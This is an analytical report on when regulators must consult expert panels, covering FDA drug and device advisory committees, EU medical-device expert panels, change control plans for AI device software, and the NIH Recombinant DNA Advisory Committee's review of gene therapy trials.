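Ten of the panel's 11 members voted against aducanumab, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee Meetings*. The FDA approved it anyway in June 2021, using accelerated approval on a basis the panel had not voted on. The agency reasoned that aducanumab reduced amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and that this was reasonably likely to help patients.

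Several members resigned in protest. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, told *The New York Times* that it might be the worst FDA approval decision he could remember. The episode led him and his colleagues to carry out the 2022 study of referrals, and he also co-wrote the 2023 study. The studies' counts come from public records that anyone can check, but one of the people behind their proposals for reform was involved in the dispute.

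FDA has no general duty to explain why it departs from a panel's advice on a drug, and it usually says little. But its medical review of aducanumab included a section that answered the panel's objections at length. Kesselheim and colleagues recommended this section as a model for future departures, even though he had resigned from the panel over the decision.

This was one of FDA's most criticized departures from a panel's advice, and also one of its best explained. The explanation let outsiders see where FDA and the panel disagreed, but FDA had still changed the basis for approval after hearing from the panel. A stronger rule would require an agency to consult its experts again before approving a product on grounds they haven't considered.

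Forrest and colleagues recount that a congressional inquiry later found that the review had been "atypical" and that FDA had collaborated inappropriately with Biogen. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, limited coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials, and Biogen gave it up in 2024.

The decision resembled FDA's 2016 approval of eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. FDA approved that drug despite a negative panel vote, and the head of its drug center overruled her own scientific reviewers. Both diseases are severe, patients had few alternatives, and in both cases FDA relied on a biological marker rather than clear proof that patients did better. FDA's defenders could cite this consistency, but it would not answer the critics' complaint that the standard was too low.

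### From seven meetings to none, and back

In 2025 FDA nearly stopped consulting panels on individual drugs. It held seven advisory committee ("adcomm") meetings, all by the end of July, according to a count by the investment bank Jefferies reported in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Over the whole year, its drug center approved 46 novel drugs, according to FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation*.

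FDA went against the panel in three of the seven cases. It approved the bladder cancer drug Zusduri and the blood cancer drug Blenrep after negative votes, and rejected SI-6603 after a positive one. That rate of 43% compares with 16% from 2020 to 2024, but seven cases are weak evidence of a change in attitude, because one different decision would have lowered the rate to 29%. The 2007 rule also did not cover Zusduri, whose active ingredient, mitomycin, is an old chemotherapy drug, so FDA could have approved it without a panel or an explanation.

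The fall in meetings is better evidence, because a senior official had argued that such meetings were unnecessary. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then director of FDA's drug center, said he was considering ending panel meetings on specific drugs. "I don't think they're needed," he said, calling them redundant and a lot of work for both the company and FDA. He later seemed to soften his position, and he resigned in November during an investigation into his personal conduct. But no drug panel met between July 2025 and the end of April 2026.

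Under the 2007 rule, FDA could in principle go on indefinitely approving new drugs without referring them to a panel, as long as it explained why in a sentence or two in each approval letter. The rule does not require FDA to justify how often it skips panels overall.

FDA did open up its decisions in another way, by starting to publish its drug rejection letters, which had often stayed confidential. According to a summary on the page of Pink Sheet's *FDA's NDA And BLA Approvals*, FDA had already released the first batch in the files of drugs it later approved, so that batch revealed less than one might expect. More recent letters, such as one that FDA (2026) sent in March, can show a company's competitors and investors why FDA rejected its drug.

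But a rejection letter is a poor substitute for a panel. FDA writes the letter after it has decided, and the letter contains no independent opinion. At a panel meeting, FDA has to explain its concerns in public while it can still change its position. *US FDA's Push For Greater Transparency* (McCaughan, 2026) draws the same contrast.

FDA also tried to decide faster. In June 2025 it announced national priority vouchers, which aimed to cut the review of selected drugs from 10–12 months to 1–2 months. Officials from several FDA offices would discuss each application at a one-day meeting. That may bring in a wider range of expertise, but it comes from inside the agency. An outside panel would be hard to fit into such a short review. In the study by Daval and colleagues, approval typically came 74 days after a positive panel vote, which is longer than an entire voucher review should take.

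### Changes of position without a panel

During the pause in meetings, several companies accused FDA of changing its mind. One was uniQure, which is developing a gene therapy for Huntington's disease that surgeons deliver into the brain. According to the company, FDA had earlier accepted a comparison of treated patients with records of untreated ones. FDA then withdrew that agreement and later demanded a new trial in which some patients would undergo sham surgery. It held no public panel meeting on the question before changing its position.

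FDA may have been right on the science, since comparisons with old records can easily mislead. But outsiders can't easily tell whether new evidence, a stricter standard or a new official caused the change, so it is hard for them to judge whether FDA is being consistent. The 2007 rule did not help uniQure, because FDA was not about to approve its treatment.

In other cases FDA rejected a product first and arranged a panel later. It turned down a cell therapy from Capricor Therapeutics in July 2025 and a melanoma treatment from Replimune in both July 2025 and April 2026. BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms* reports that in the summer of 2026 FDA scheduled panel meetings on both. Capricor had produced favorable results from a large trial after its rejection, which is a good reason to look again. The timing for Replimune was odder, because the July 30 meeting left FDA three days to consider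 the advice before its target decision date of August 2.

A third company, Sydnexis, appealed FDA's rejection of its eye drops for short-sighted children. Its chief executive said that he met the head of the drug center in May 2026 and couldn't get a clear explanation of the agency's concern. The meeting was on her last day in the job, and the company then learned that its product would go to a panel.

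Nicholas Richardson, a former FDA official, attributed the return of panels directly to changes in leadership. FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and its head of biological products, Vinay Prasad, had both cut back on the meetings, and both left in the spring of 2026. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, wanted more of them. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that Diamantas has now resigned too, effective December 4, and that Sara Brenner is to replace him. She will be the third person to lead FDA this year. The law on consultation did not change during this period, so a company's chance of a public hearing depended heavily on when it applied.

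### Are panels on single drugs worth the trouble?

In March 2026 a senior FDA official told reporters that panel meetings were costly and slow, and that they often rewarded showmanship over science. Fierce Biotech's *FDA to end 9-month advisory committee drought with April review of AstraZeneca's oral cancer drugs* quotes him on the money companies spend choosing speakers for the public part of the meeting. He also said that some panel members don't read the material, and that some have financial conflicts of interest for which FDA has granted many waivers.

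*Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees Frequently Tied to Pharma-Funded Groups* (Millman, 2026) describes a study which found that the members who represent patients and consumers often have links to organizations that drug companies fund. However, Zhang and colleagues found that neither public speakers nor members' conflicts of interest made disagreement between the panel and the FDA more likely. That is only partly reassuring, because the same pressures could sway the panel and the agency in the same direction.

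Both sides of the debate over drug panels could cite the first one held after the nine-month gap, on April 30, 2026. It voted 6–3 against camizestrant, a breast cancer drug from AstraZeneca, and 7–1 in favor of a new use for the company's drug Truqap. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA cancer official who attended, agreed that camizestrant "absolutely" needed a public discussion. But she thought the panel had become fixated on whether patients lived longer, a question the trial was too small to answer, McKenzie reports in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial design*. FDA and AstraZeneca had both pointed out this limit at the start.

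FDA is responsible for some of its panels' weaknesses. In May 2025 a hiring freeze kept it from recruiting temporary members who knew the particular diseases on a cancer panel's agenda. Before the summer meetings on Capricor and Replimune, the committee had only four standing members, and FDA could wait until two days beforehand to name the rest. Peter Pitts, who once ran FDA's advisory committees, warned that the agency could fill every seat without finding the right people. If FDA neglects its panels, it can later cite their poor quality as a reason not to consult them.

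The choice of members can also decide the result. In 2025 FDA held two special "expert panels" outside the usual committee system, on antidepressants in pregnancy and on hormone treatment for menopause, and medical experts criticized both as one-sided. In July 2026 one of FDA's advisory committees considered peptides, a group of unapproved drugs popular with followers of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. The Associated Press reported that the members included people who promote peptides (Perrone, 2026, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*). The committee narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides despite a lack of solid evidence that they are safe or effective (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). If FDA follows that advice, a study that measures how often FDA agrees with its committees will count the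 case as a success.

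## Medical devices: a duty dropped in the United States and introduced in Europe

FDA also decides whether companies may sell medical devices, from bandages to artificial hearts. From 1976 to 1990 it had to consult an expert panel on every application for premarket approval, the full review that US law reserves for the riskiest devices. Congress then let FDA choose which applications to refer to a panel. Since 2021, the organizations that certify devices in the European Union have had to submit their assessments of certain high-risk devices to outside experts.

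### What the 1976 law required

Congress sorted medical devices into three classes by risk. Devices in classes I and II must meet rules such as those on manufacturing and reporting. A class III device, such as a replacement heart valve, generally needs premarket approval. To get it, the company must give FDA reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 94-295* (1976) required the health secretary, who delegates this work to FDA, to refer device approval applications to "the appropriate panel." The panel had to send back a recommendation with its reasons and the underlying data. FDA set the panel's deadline but had to make its own decision within 180 days of receiving the application, including the time the panel took. FDA had to consider the recommendation, but this section of the law did not require it to respond to the panel or explain why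 it disagreed.

The panel had one small power. The law listed what an application had to contain, and FDA could add to that list only with the panel's agreement. That provision is still in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e*.

Experts could also take part in appeals. A company whose application FDA had refused could ask for a review by a committee of experts or for a formal hearing, where a member of the original panel had to testify on request. Anyone with an interest in the matter could challenge an approval in the same ways.

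At the time, Congress did not require FDA to consult committees on drugs. *Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (1992), a review by the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, gives one reason why panels mattered more for devices: most of FDA's device reviewers were engineers, and the panels were their main source of clinical expertise. FDA usually paid one panel member as the primary reviewer of each application. A panel of surgeons therefore supplied knowledge that the staff lacked, which is a better reason to require consultation than having the panel repeat the staff's work.

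Congress was divided over advisory committees, however. In 1976, the year the device law passed, a House committee examined how FDA used its drug panels. According to the Institute of Medicine, the House committee urged FDA to rely mainly on its own staff and consult panels only in exceptional cases. It also told FDA to stop asking for advice on matters the agency had already decided.

The duty to consult experts covered few devices. Most devices reach the US market through a shorter route called 510(k), in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In fiscal year 1990, FDA received 79 new applications for premarket approval and 5,831 submissions under 510(k), so the duty applied to about 1.3% of the total.

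Even some class III devices escaped it. Until FDA called for full applications, companies could keep selling types that had been on the market before the law passed and could introduce equivalent products through 510(k). As of 1990, FDA had neither called for applications for about 130 of these types nor moved them to a lower class. One was the silicone gel breast implant. A panel reviewed its safety and effectiveness in November 1991 and February 1992, more than 15 years after the law passed.

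### What changed in 1990

The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 ended automatic referral. Under the current U.S. Code, FDA may send an application to a panel on its own initiative, and must do so if the applicant asks, unless it finds that the information the panel would review "substantially duplicates information which has previously been reviewed by a panel."

FDA's discretion over referral looks fairly wide, although the Institute of Medicine described it as "some limited discretion." The law contains no criteria for when FDA should refer an application on its own initiative and, unlike the later rule for new drugs, does not require a written reason for not referring one.

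In practice, FDA has generally sent panels the first device of a new kind and let its staff handle later ones once they understand the issues. This uses scarce experts sensibly, and the exception for duplicate information supports it. But it leaves the staff to ensure equal treatment, for example by requiring the same one year of follow-up from the second company that a panel accepted from the first, or by explaining why the standard differs.

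The applicant's right to request a panel is unusual, and it gives companies some protection against a regulator that would rather avoid a public discussion. A company that expects approval has little reason to risk a panel, but one that expects a refusal may hope that practicing doctors will be more sympathetic than FDA staff. The right therefore probably strengthens the selection effect, because it adds disputed applications to the difficult ones FDA already refers. Patients and independent scientists have no matching right to demand a panel before approval, even if they think FDA is about to be too lenient.

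Congress still required review in some cases. The *Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990* required companies to monitor certain implants and life-supporting devices after they went on sale. FDA could not approve a company's monitoring plan until a qualified scientific and technical committee had reviewed it, though the act did not require the members to come from outside FDA. Since 2012, FDA has also had to hold a panel meeting before it orders the makers of an old class III device type to apply for premarket approval.

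The 1990 act also gave FDA two new emergency powers, neither of which depends on a panel. If a device will probably cause serious harm or death, FDA must order companies to stop distributing it and tell doctors to stop using it. The company can have an informal hearing within 10 days, after which FDA may order a recall. FDA can also suspend an approval after offering a hearing, but it must then move quickly to withdraw the approval permanently. The law mentions scientific advice from a panel only at that stage, and only "where appropriate." The pesticide law is stricter, since EPA must consult its panel promptly after an emergency suspension.

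### Did approvals become faster?

The change of 1990 looks like a natural experiment on whether mandatory consultation slows decisions. Unfortunately, the evidence is thin.

The Institute of Medicine reported that device panels met less often in 1991 than in 1988, while drug committees met over 50% more often. But the act became law in late November 1990, so most of that period came before the change. New applications for premarket approval also fell from 96 in fiscal 1988 to 75 in fiscal 1991, which would have reduced the panels' work even under the old rule.

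FDA's *Office of Device Evaluation Annual Report Fiscal Year 1996* counts 25 panel meetings that year, with at least one for each of the 16 panels. FDA received 44 new applications and approved 43, some of which had arrived in earlier years. These figures don't show what share of applications the panels reviewed, because one meeting can cover several devices and panels also advised on other matters, such as a product's risk class.

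The figures on review times start too late to show what happened when the duty ended. FDA's report compares average times for premarket approvals from 1992 to 1996, all after the change. The table shows the averages for two of those years beside those for 510(k) submissions, which the referral duty never covered. The earlier 510(k) figures come from Informa Pharma Intelligence's *510(k) Average Total Review Time Increases 24% to 126 Days*. All the averages include time that FDA spent waiting for companies.

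| Fiscal year | Premarket approval | 510(k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | no figure | 102 days |
| 1992 | not given in the text | 126 days |
| 1995 | 357 days | 178 days |
| 1996 | 344 days | 145 days |

Five years after the duty ended, FDA's own share of approval time was still well over the 180 days set by law, averaging 276 days in 1995 and 289 in 1996. Removing the duty clearly wasn't enough to make FDA meet its deadline, but reviews might have been even slower if every application had gone to a panel.

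Later figures are also inconclusive. FDA (1998) reported its shortest review times in a decade for any substantial number of premarket applications, and attributed them to years of work on old cases. Decisions then took an average of 411 days in 2001 and 364 in 2002, according to *CDRH Improves PMA Review Times by 11%* (Dickinson, 2003). The legal rule on referral had not changed in the meantime, so something else must explain much of the change in review times.

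The 510(k) figures also suggest that factors other than the panel rule affected review times. Reviews of these devices slowed by about 24% between 1991 and 1992, although the panel duty had never applied to them. If premarket approvals also slowed in those years, an observer might wrongly attribute the slowdown to the new panel rule.

FDA changed in other ways at about the same time. A month before the act passed, it merged its separate device committees into one committee with 16 panels, which made it easier to borrow members and reach a quorum. David Kessler became commissioner in late 1990, and in April 1992 he formed a group to improve the review of clinical evidence. The group's audit found major weaknesses in companies' submissions, according to Informa Pharma Intelligence's *CDRH Audit of Clinical Data in Device Applications*. FDA also recruited more doctors, including nine medical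 officers in fiscal 1996. Tougher standards could have lengthened reviews, while more clinical staff could have shortened them and made panels less necessary.

People at the time disagreed about whether panels caused delay. A commission on drug approval argued in 1982 that outside experts would speed up reviews, and another official committee recommended in 1991 that FDA use its panels more and earlier. The Institute of Medicine found little analysis behind such claims. FDA usually answered that using committees more would require more staff to prepare the meetings.

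A better study would look at the second and third devices of each kind, which had to go to a panel before 1990 but usually didn't afterwards. A researcher could estimate how much time a panel adds by comparing their review times in the two periods and subtracting the change in 510(k) times, to allow for general changes at FDA. The researcher would also have to compare later recalls and new safety restrictions to find out whether decisions got worse.

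### Europe: experts who check the certifier

No central agency approves most medical devices in the European Union. A manufacturer of a high-risk device hires and pays a notified body, an organization that a national government has authorized to assess and certify devices. There are around 50 notified bodies, often private companies. Two of them might judge similar implants differently, and a manufacturer might look for the more lenient one.

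Article 54 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, adds an expert panel to the assessment of class III implants, such as hip replacements and pacemakers, and certain class IIb devices that deliver or remove medicines, such as some infusion pumps. The notified body must usually send its assessment of the clinical evidence, along with the manufacturer's documents, to the European Commission, which passes them to a panel. The European Medicines Agency has run the panels' secretariat since 2022.

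The clock starts when the panel receives the file:

- Within 21 days, the panel decides whether to give an opinion. If it declines, it must give its reasons, and the notified body can go ahead.
- Within 60 days of receiving the file, the panel must deliver any opinion. Screening counts toward this limit, so a panel that uses all 21 days has 39 left.
- If the panel has not delivered an opinion by day 60, the notified body can proceed without one.

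The notified body must therefore submit the file, but the panel can choose whether to review it in depth. The panel considers whether the device or the related procedure is novel and could have a major effect on health, whether the balance of benefits and risks has worsened for that group of devices, and whether reports of serious incidents have increased significantly.

The last two criteria can apply to a familiar design, such as a standard hip implant, if similar implants have started to fail. The new US rule on reactor reviews has no equally clear way to return an old problem to review.

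The panel's opinion does not bind the notified body. If the panel finds the clinical evidence too weak, the notified body may have to advise the manufacturer to limit the device to certain patients or run further studies, or it may shorten the certificate's validity. A notified body that does not follow the opinion must give a full justification, and the Commission must publish the opinion and the justification, subject to confidentiality.

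Treating a panel's silence as permission keeps a slow panel from blocking a useful device, but an overworked panel may let files through because it has run out of time. An observer who sees only the certificate can't tell whether the panel had no concerns or never finished its work. It therefore matters that a panel must explain a decision not to give an opinion, although it doesn't have to explain a missed deadline.

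The regulation also lets a notified body skip the consultation in three cases. The first is when it renews a certificate. The second is when a manufacturer has modified its own device without changing its purpose and has shown that the changes do not worsen the balance of benefits and risks. The third is when the EU has adopted common specifications for the clinical evaluation of that type of device and the notified body confirms that the manufacturer followed them. These exemptions save time on familiar products, but the second depends on a notified body's judgment about a client's device.

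A shared panel could make notified bodies' decisions more consistent, because the same specialists would see assessments from different bodies. The effect depends on how many files the panel examines in depth and whether it applies the same standard each time. The Commission must publish an annual overview that includes cases where notified bodies did not follow the advice. Researchers could study these cases, but they would also need the files that the panels declined to review to judge whether the panels treated files equally.

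The Commission proposed a wider revision of the regulation in December 2025. To become law, the proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments.

### Approving software changes in advance

Manufacturers keep changing devices after they go on sale. Under US law, the maker of a device with premarket approval normally needs FDA's permission, through a supplemental application, for any change that affects safety or effectiveness. For a change to how the device is manufactured, the company can instead send FDA a notice and distribute the changed device after 30 days unless FDA objects.

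Supplements are far more common than new applications. In fiscal 1996 FDA received 415 of them, more than nine for every new application, and took an average of 182 days to review one. But in a trial that began in April 1996, FDA staff discussed seven supplements directly with the companies and finished each review in less than five working days. The trial excluded changes that needed clinical studies or panel review.

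Even five days for every change would burden a company that improves its software every few weeks. In 2022 Congress therefore allowed FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes and how the company will test them. Under the U.S. Code, a change needs no supplement if it is "consistent with a predetermined change control plan" that FDA has approved. In its guidance for AI software, FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

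In an invented example, a company sells a defibrillator for public places such as airports. Its software determines whether a collapsed person's heart needs a shock. The company wants to retrain the software on new recordings from adults. FDA approves a plan under which each new version must pass a test on 5,000 recordings kept out of training. Of these, 1,000 show a rhythm that needs a shock. The software must recognize at least 990 of them, and it may recommend an unnecessary shock for no more than 40 of the other 4,000.

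| Proposed version | Dangerous rhythms found | Unnecessary shocks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained on more adults | 994 | 32 | The company can release it |
| Retrained to be more sensitive | 997 | 55 | It fails the test |
| Adapted for small children | 995 | 30 | The company needs a supplement |

The second version finds more dangerous rhythms but fails because it would give shocks to too many people who don't need them. The third gets good results, but they don't bring it within the plan, because FDA agreed only to retraining for adults and the test recordings provide little evidence about children.

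If such a plan let each version miss up to five more dangerous rhythms than its predecessor, then after ten updates the software could miss 50 more than the version FDA approved, even though every update had passed. Fixed limits prevent this. The 2022 law addresses a related problem in the 510(k) route by requiring a company that wants to show its product is equivalent to an existing device to compare it with the version FDA originally cleared or approved, not one changed under a plan.

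A company could also try dozens of versions on the same recordings until one passed by luck. The plan could limit the number of attempts or require new recordings. FDA can require the company to notify it if the device does not work as intended under the plan, but FDA would then learn of the problem only after release.

Agreeing on changes in advance is older than AI. Under the 1976 law, instead of filing the usual application, a company could agree with FDA on a protocol for developing a device, including "the changes which may be made in the device." FDA originally had to ask a panel for a recommendation on any protocol that seemed suitable for this route. Congress ended that automatic referral too in 1997, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Section 360e* record.

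Today's change control plans do not require panel review either, but FDA can refer an application that contains such a plan to a panel. The experts could then examine the plan's limits and tests once instead of reviewing every update, which would suit a panel that meets only a few times a year. This approach works best when the company can predict what will change and how to measure the result, which is much easier for a defibrillator than for a general-purpose AI model (discussed in a later section).

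### Optional advice on generative AI

FDA has also sought outside advice on medical AI, though it had no duty to do so. In 2023 it announced a Digital Health Advisory Committee, whose subjects include AI, virtual reality and wearable devices. The committee first met in November 2024, to discuss devices that use generative AI (software that produces new material such as text or images). FDA asked how it should evaluate such devices before they go on sale and monitor them afterwards. In November 2025 the committee discussed generative AI for mental health, including a hypothetical chatbot for treating depression.

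Neither meeting concerned a particular company's application, so the experts could discuss standards before FDA had to apply them to a product. This could help FDA treat the first few companies alike. But FDA can easily set aside general advice when an application arrives, because it does not have to bring the application back to the committee or explain how its decision fits the committee's recommendations.

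## Gene therapy trials: from reviewing every protocol to reviewing exceptions

Gene therapy treats disease by adding or repairing genes in a patient's cells, usually with a disabled virus, called a vector, that carries the new gene. Before researchers in the United States test a gene therapy on people, they write a protocol, a plan that sets out who may take part, what dose they get and how doctors will watch for harm. For several years an expert panel, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), reviewed nearly every protocol. It then reviewed only some in public, then hardly any, and since 2019 it has reviewed none.

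### How the duty shrank

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, set up the RAC in 1974 to advise on the risks of combining DNA from different organisms in the laboratory. According to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, this research had proved generally safe by 1982 and the panel's work was winding down. A presidential commission suggested a new task in its report on the ethics of genetic engineering, and in 1983 and 1984 the RAC moved into reviewing experiments on people.

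The duty to consult the NIH committee came from NIH's guidelines rather than a statute, so NIH could loosen it by itself, whereas only Congress can end the reactor committee's reviews. The duty covered any institution that received NIH money for this kind of research, even if a company paid for the particular trial.

The RAC approved its first protocol in December 1988. Researchers wanted to mark cancer patients' white blood cells with a gene to track where the cells went. By 1995 the panel had recommended 113 protocols for approval, according to NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000). Many of the newer protocols resembled trials the panel had already discussed, and FDA was reviewing them too.

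NIH responded by cutting the duty back in stages. In April 1995 it exempted protocols that were not novel. From December 1996 the RAC looked quickly at every protocol and discussed only the novel ones in public. NIH also proposed abolishing the panel in 1996. It dropped the plan after public resistance, but in October 1997 it removed the RAC's power to approve protocols, which left the panel purely advisory.

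The table combines figures from NIH and the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014). The last row comes from Finch and Gostin's *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* (2026).

| Period | New trials | Share of protocols the RAC chose for public review |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | fewer than 20 protocols a year on average, 1988–1995 | 100% |
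| 1999–2000 | 55 applications to FDA in fiscal 1999 | about 10% |
| 2002 | no figure | 37% |
| 2012 | about 40–60 applications to FDA a year | 20% |
| 2016–2018 | no figure | about 1% |

The workload seems to have grown a lot during the 1990s, when NIH stopped reviewing every protocol, although counts of protocols and applications are not quite comparable because one application to FDA can cover several trials. Volume explains much less of the later changes in public review. FDA received about as many applications a year around 2012 as in 1999, but the share of protocols reviewed publicly roughly quadrupled by 2002 and then fell again. The rise followed a patient's death, and the fall probably had more to do with growing familiarity with the treatments than with volume.

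The RAC's timetable gives a rough idea of the delay. By 2013, researchers learned within 15 days whether the panel had picked their protocol. Those whose protocols were picked answered written questions and then presented the trial at one of the panel's quarterly meetings, so they might wait about three months for a public discussion. FDA, by comparison, had 30 days to let a trial start or put it on hold.

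### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

In September 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania after doctors gave him a modified adenovirus, a type of virus that can cause colds. He had an inherited disorder that makes it hard for the liver to dispose of ammonia. NIH presumed that his death was the first caused directly by gene transfer in the field's ten-year history.

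According to press accounts from the time, the RAC discussed this trial's protocol in December 1995, while it still had the power to approve novel trials. Members were uneasy about sending the virus straight into the liver, so the researchers agreed to put it into the bloodstream through a vein instead. FDA later had them go back to the liver, reasoning that the virus would end up there anyway, and nobody told the RAC.

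Nobody can say whether the original change would have saved Gelsinger. FDA had a scientific reason for its decision, and the RAC might have accepted it, but the panel never heard the reason or had a chance to reply.

According to the Institute of Medicine, investigators found other failings, including unapproved changes to the protocol, omissions in the consent documents, researchers' conflicts of interest and poor reporting of adverse events (harm to patients during the trial). The university's ethics board also lacked resources.

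The reporting problem went well beyond Pennsylvania. NIH's guidelines required researchers to report every serious adverse event immediately. After the death, NIH wrote to about 70 researchers who were using the same or a similar method and asked for their safety data. Many researchers and companies had not sent such reports when the events happened, or had marked them confidential. FDA had its own reporting rules, but the law generally kept it from publishing what it received. The RAC could therefore approve a vector in one trial and never learn that it had made patients ill in others.

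The timing of reviews was another weakness. Since 1997, researchers had been free to enroll patients before the RAC discussed their trial, and FDA could authorize a trial that the panel had not seen. An NIH working group considered restoring the RAC's power to approve trials. Some thought that losing this power had made serving on the panel less attractive and had signaled that its recommendations were unimportant. But when the working group pressed the RAC's members, they said they mainly wanted an assurance that no patient would enter a novel trial before they had finished reviewing it.

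In 2000, NIH barred local biosafety committees from giving final approval until the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) had finished its review. This made consultation mandatory without giving the RAC a veto, much like the reactor committee's role. The working group did, however, want researchers who rejected the RAC's advice to explain why in detail.

### Reviewing a plan but not its changes

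The new rule dealt with trials that started too early. It did less about trials that changed after the panel had reviewed them, which was the problem with the liver injection.

Around 2000, FDA had 206 active gene transfer applications and received more than 900 changes to them each year, or about 16 for every new application. To review them all, a panel that met four times a year would have had to discuss about 225 changes at each meeting. Most were presumably minor, but a change in dose or route of administration can matter more than anything in the original plan.

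The RAC later partly addressed this through a group of its clinical members, who met quarterly to examine serious adverse events that might be related to the trials, along with summaries of more than 400 amendments and annual reports. They looked for patterns across trials and reported them to the full panel. The Institute of Medicine wanted to go further by having researchers send NIH every amendment and having NIH check, before the first patient enrolled, that no late change had undermined an earlier decision to exempt the trial from review.

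The proposal did not specify which later amendments would send a trial back to the panel. The rules for existing reactors contain such a test, which the owner must apply to each change. A test for gene therapy could cover changes to the route of administration, the maximum dose and the kinds of patients who may enroll, as well as any departure from the panel's requests. The last criterion would have covered the return to the liver, however small FDA thought the difference was, and it would be easy to apply because the panel's requests are already in writing.

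### The Institute of Medicine's criteria

NIH asked the Institute of Medicine whether the RAC still needed to review individual trials, and the institute published its report in December 2013. The report found that most reviews no longer added benefits beyond those of other oversight bodies and might be holding back science, according to the press release *New IOM report assesses oversight of clinical gene transfer protocols* (Medical Xpress, 2013).

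The report proposed a test with two parts. First, the other bodies must be unable to review the protocol adequately. Second, the protocol must meet at least one of three criteria:

- It uses a new vector, genetic material or method of delivery for the first time in humans, so the risk is unknown.
- Its safety data come from a new preclinical model, such as a new kind of test animal, whose value nobody has confirmed.
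- Its vector, gene or method of delivery may have toxic effects that are not widely known, which could make it hard for regulators to evaluate the protocol rigorously.

NIH's director could also send a protocol to the RAC because it raised serious social or ethical concerns, even if it failed the test.

The report defined novelty narrowly. A known treatment would not count as novel if it were tried on a new disease or on vulnerable patients, or used to enhance healthy people, because other bodies could judge those questions. Under the guidelines then in force, however, a new clinical use could be enough to justify a public discussion.

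To show how the test would work, the Institute of Medicine applied it to three trials that the RAC had recently picked for public review.

| Trial | Why the RAC picked it | Result under the new test |
|---|---|---|
| A virus given through a vein to patients with brain tumors | Earlier trials had found traces of the virus in patients' blood, and one patient had a serious reaction | Possible review, under the third criterion |
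| A gene injected into the brain and spinal cord of children with a rare nerve disease | The gene, the route and the disease were all new | Review, under the first criterion |
| A late-stage trial of a virus for head and neck cancer | It was the product's first US trial, and members had questions about the study's design | No review |

The first trial shows why the third criterion is useful. It can send a familiar vector back for review when problems appear, as "noteworthy" might in the nuclear "novel or noteworthy" test. But the criterion works only if somebody collects reports of harm from many trials. In 1999 it would probably have missed the dangers of adenoviruses, because many of the reports had never reached NIH.

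The second trial shows a weakness in the first part of the test. The report concluded that the trial would get a review because the gene and route were new, but it didn't explain why FDA and the local boards couldn't assess the trial adequately. Judging whether these bodies can assess a trial is much harder than checking whether anyone has used a vector before, and two officials could easily disagree about it.

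### Who pulls the trigger

Until then the RAC had largely chosen which protocols it reviewed. The guidelines required recommendations from at least three members before NIH's staff called a public review, and in practice NIH waited for five. The report criticized a "self-perpetuating body" that both selected protocols and reviewed them, and recommended that NIH's director make the selection in consultation with the local boards.

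When NIH adopted the three criteria in 2016, it gave local boards a larger role than the report had proposed. The ethics board and biosafety committee at the first trial site had to check each protocol against the criteria, according to Relias Media's *What You Don't Know About NIH RAC Review Changes Could Hurt*. NIH's director could still send a protocol to the RAC. About 1% of protocols then went to the RAC, Finch and Gostin report, compared with 20% in 2012.

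Stricter criteria must explain part of this fall, but the change in who applied them may also have contributed. A local board that asked for a national review would delay its own institution's trial and might seem to admit that it lacked expertise. Nobody has separated the two effects. A researcher could do so by asking former RAC members how many of a sample of the protocols from 2016 to 2018 met the criteria.

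Local boards may also apply the same criteria differently. The Institute of Medicine cites a 2011 review which found that ethics boards sometimes made inconsistent recommendations about identical protocols. The United States had about 4,000 such boards in 2008, and even those that reviewed many gene therapy trials had limited experience of them compared with other fields. If boards disagree about whether to approve a trial, they will probably also disagree about whether to refer it. A single national panel would avoid disagreement between boards, although its own judgments might vary between meetings.

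### Redundant safety review, irreplaceable forum?

The argument for ending the RAC's reviews was that the rest of the oversight system had greatly improved. FDA knew little about recombinant DNA in 1974, but by 2013 it had an office of gene and cell therapy specialists and asked for far more detail than the RAC on animal tests and manufacturing. Each trial also needed approval from an ethics board, which protects patients, and a biosafety committee, which looks at risks to staff and the environment. Some early fears, such as the accidental creation of infectious new germs, had not come true. Britain had already moved most of its gene therapy committee's work to other bodies. People in drug development reported that this was more efficient and did not affect safety, though they had an interest in lighter rules.

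Some evidence suggests that the RAC still improved trials. A study of 53 public reviews from December 2000 to June 2004 found that members most often raised concerns about the choice of patients, especially the need to exclude those at greater risk. They also questioned how quickly doses would rise and how researchers would measure safety. However, the study did not record how serious the concerns were or whether FDA would have raised them anyway. It also covered only protocols that the RAC had picked for discussion, so the reviews look more productive than they would have if the RAC had reviewed every protocol.

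A better argument from the RAC's defenders was that it was the only one of the four bodies that reviewed trials in public. FDA keeps its reviews closed at this stage because companies' applications contain trade secrets, and ethics boards usually meet in private. Under federal rules, ethics boards also should not weigh the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy. The RAC could discuss those effects. Anyone could attend its meetings, speak or read the transcript, so a patient considering a trial could find out what independent experts thought of it.

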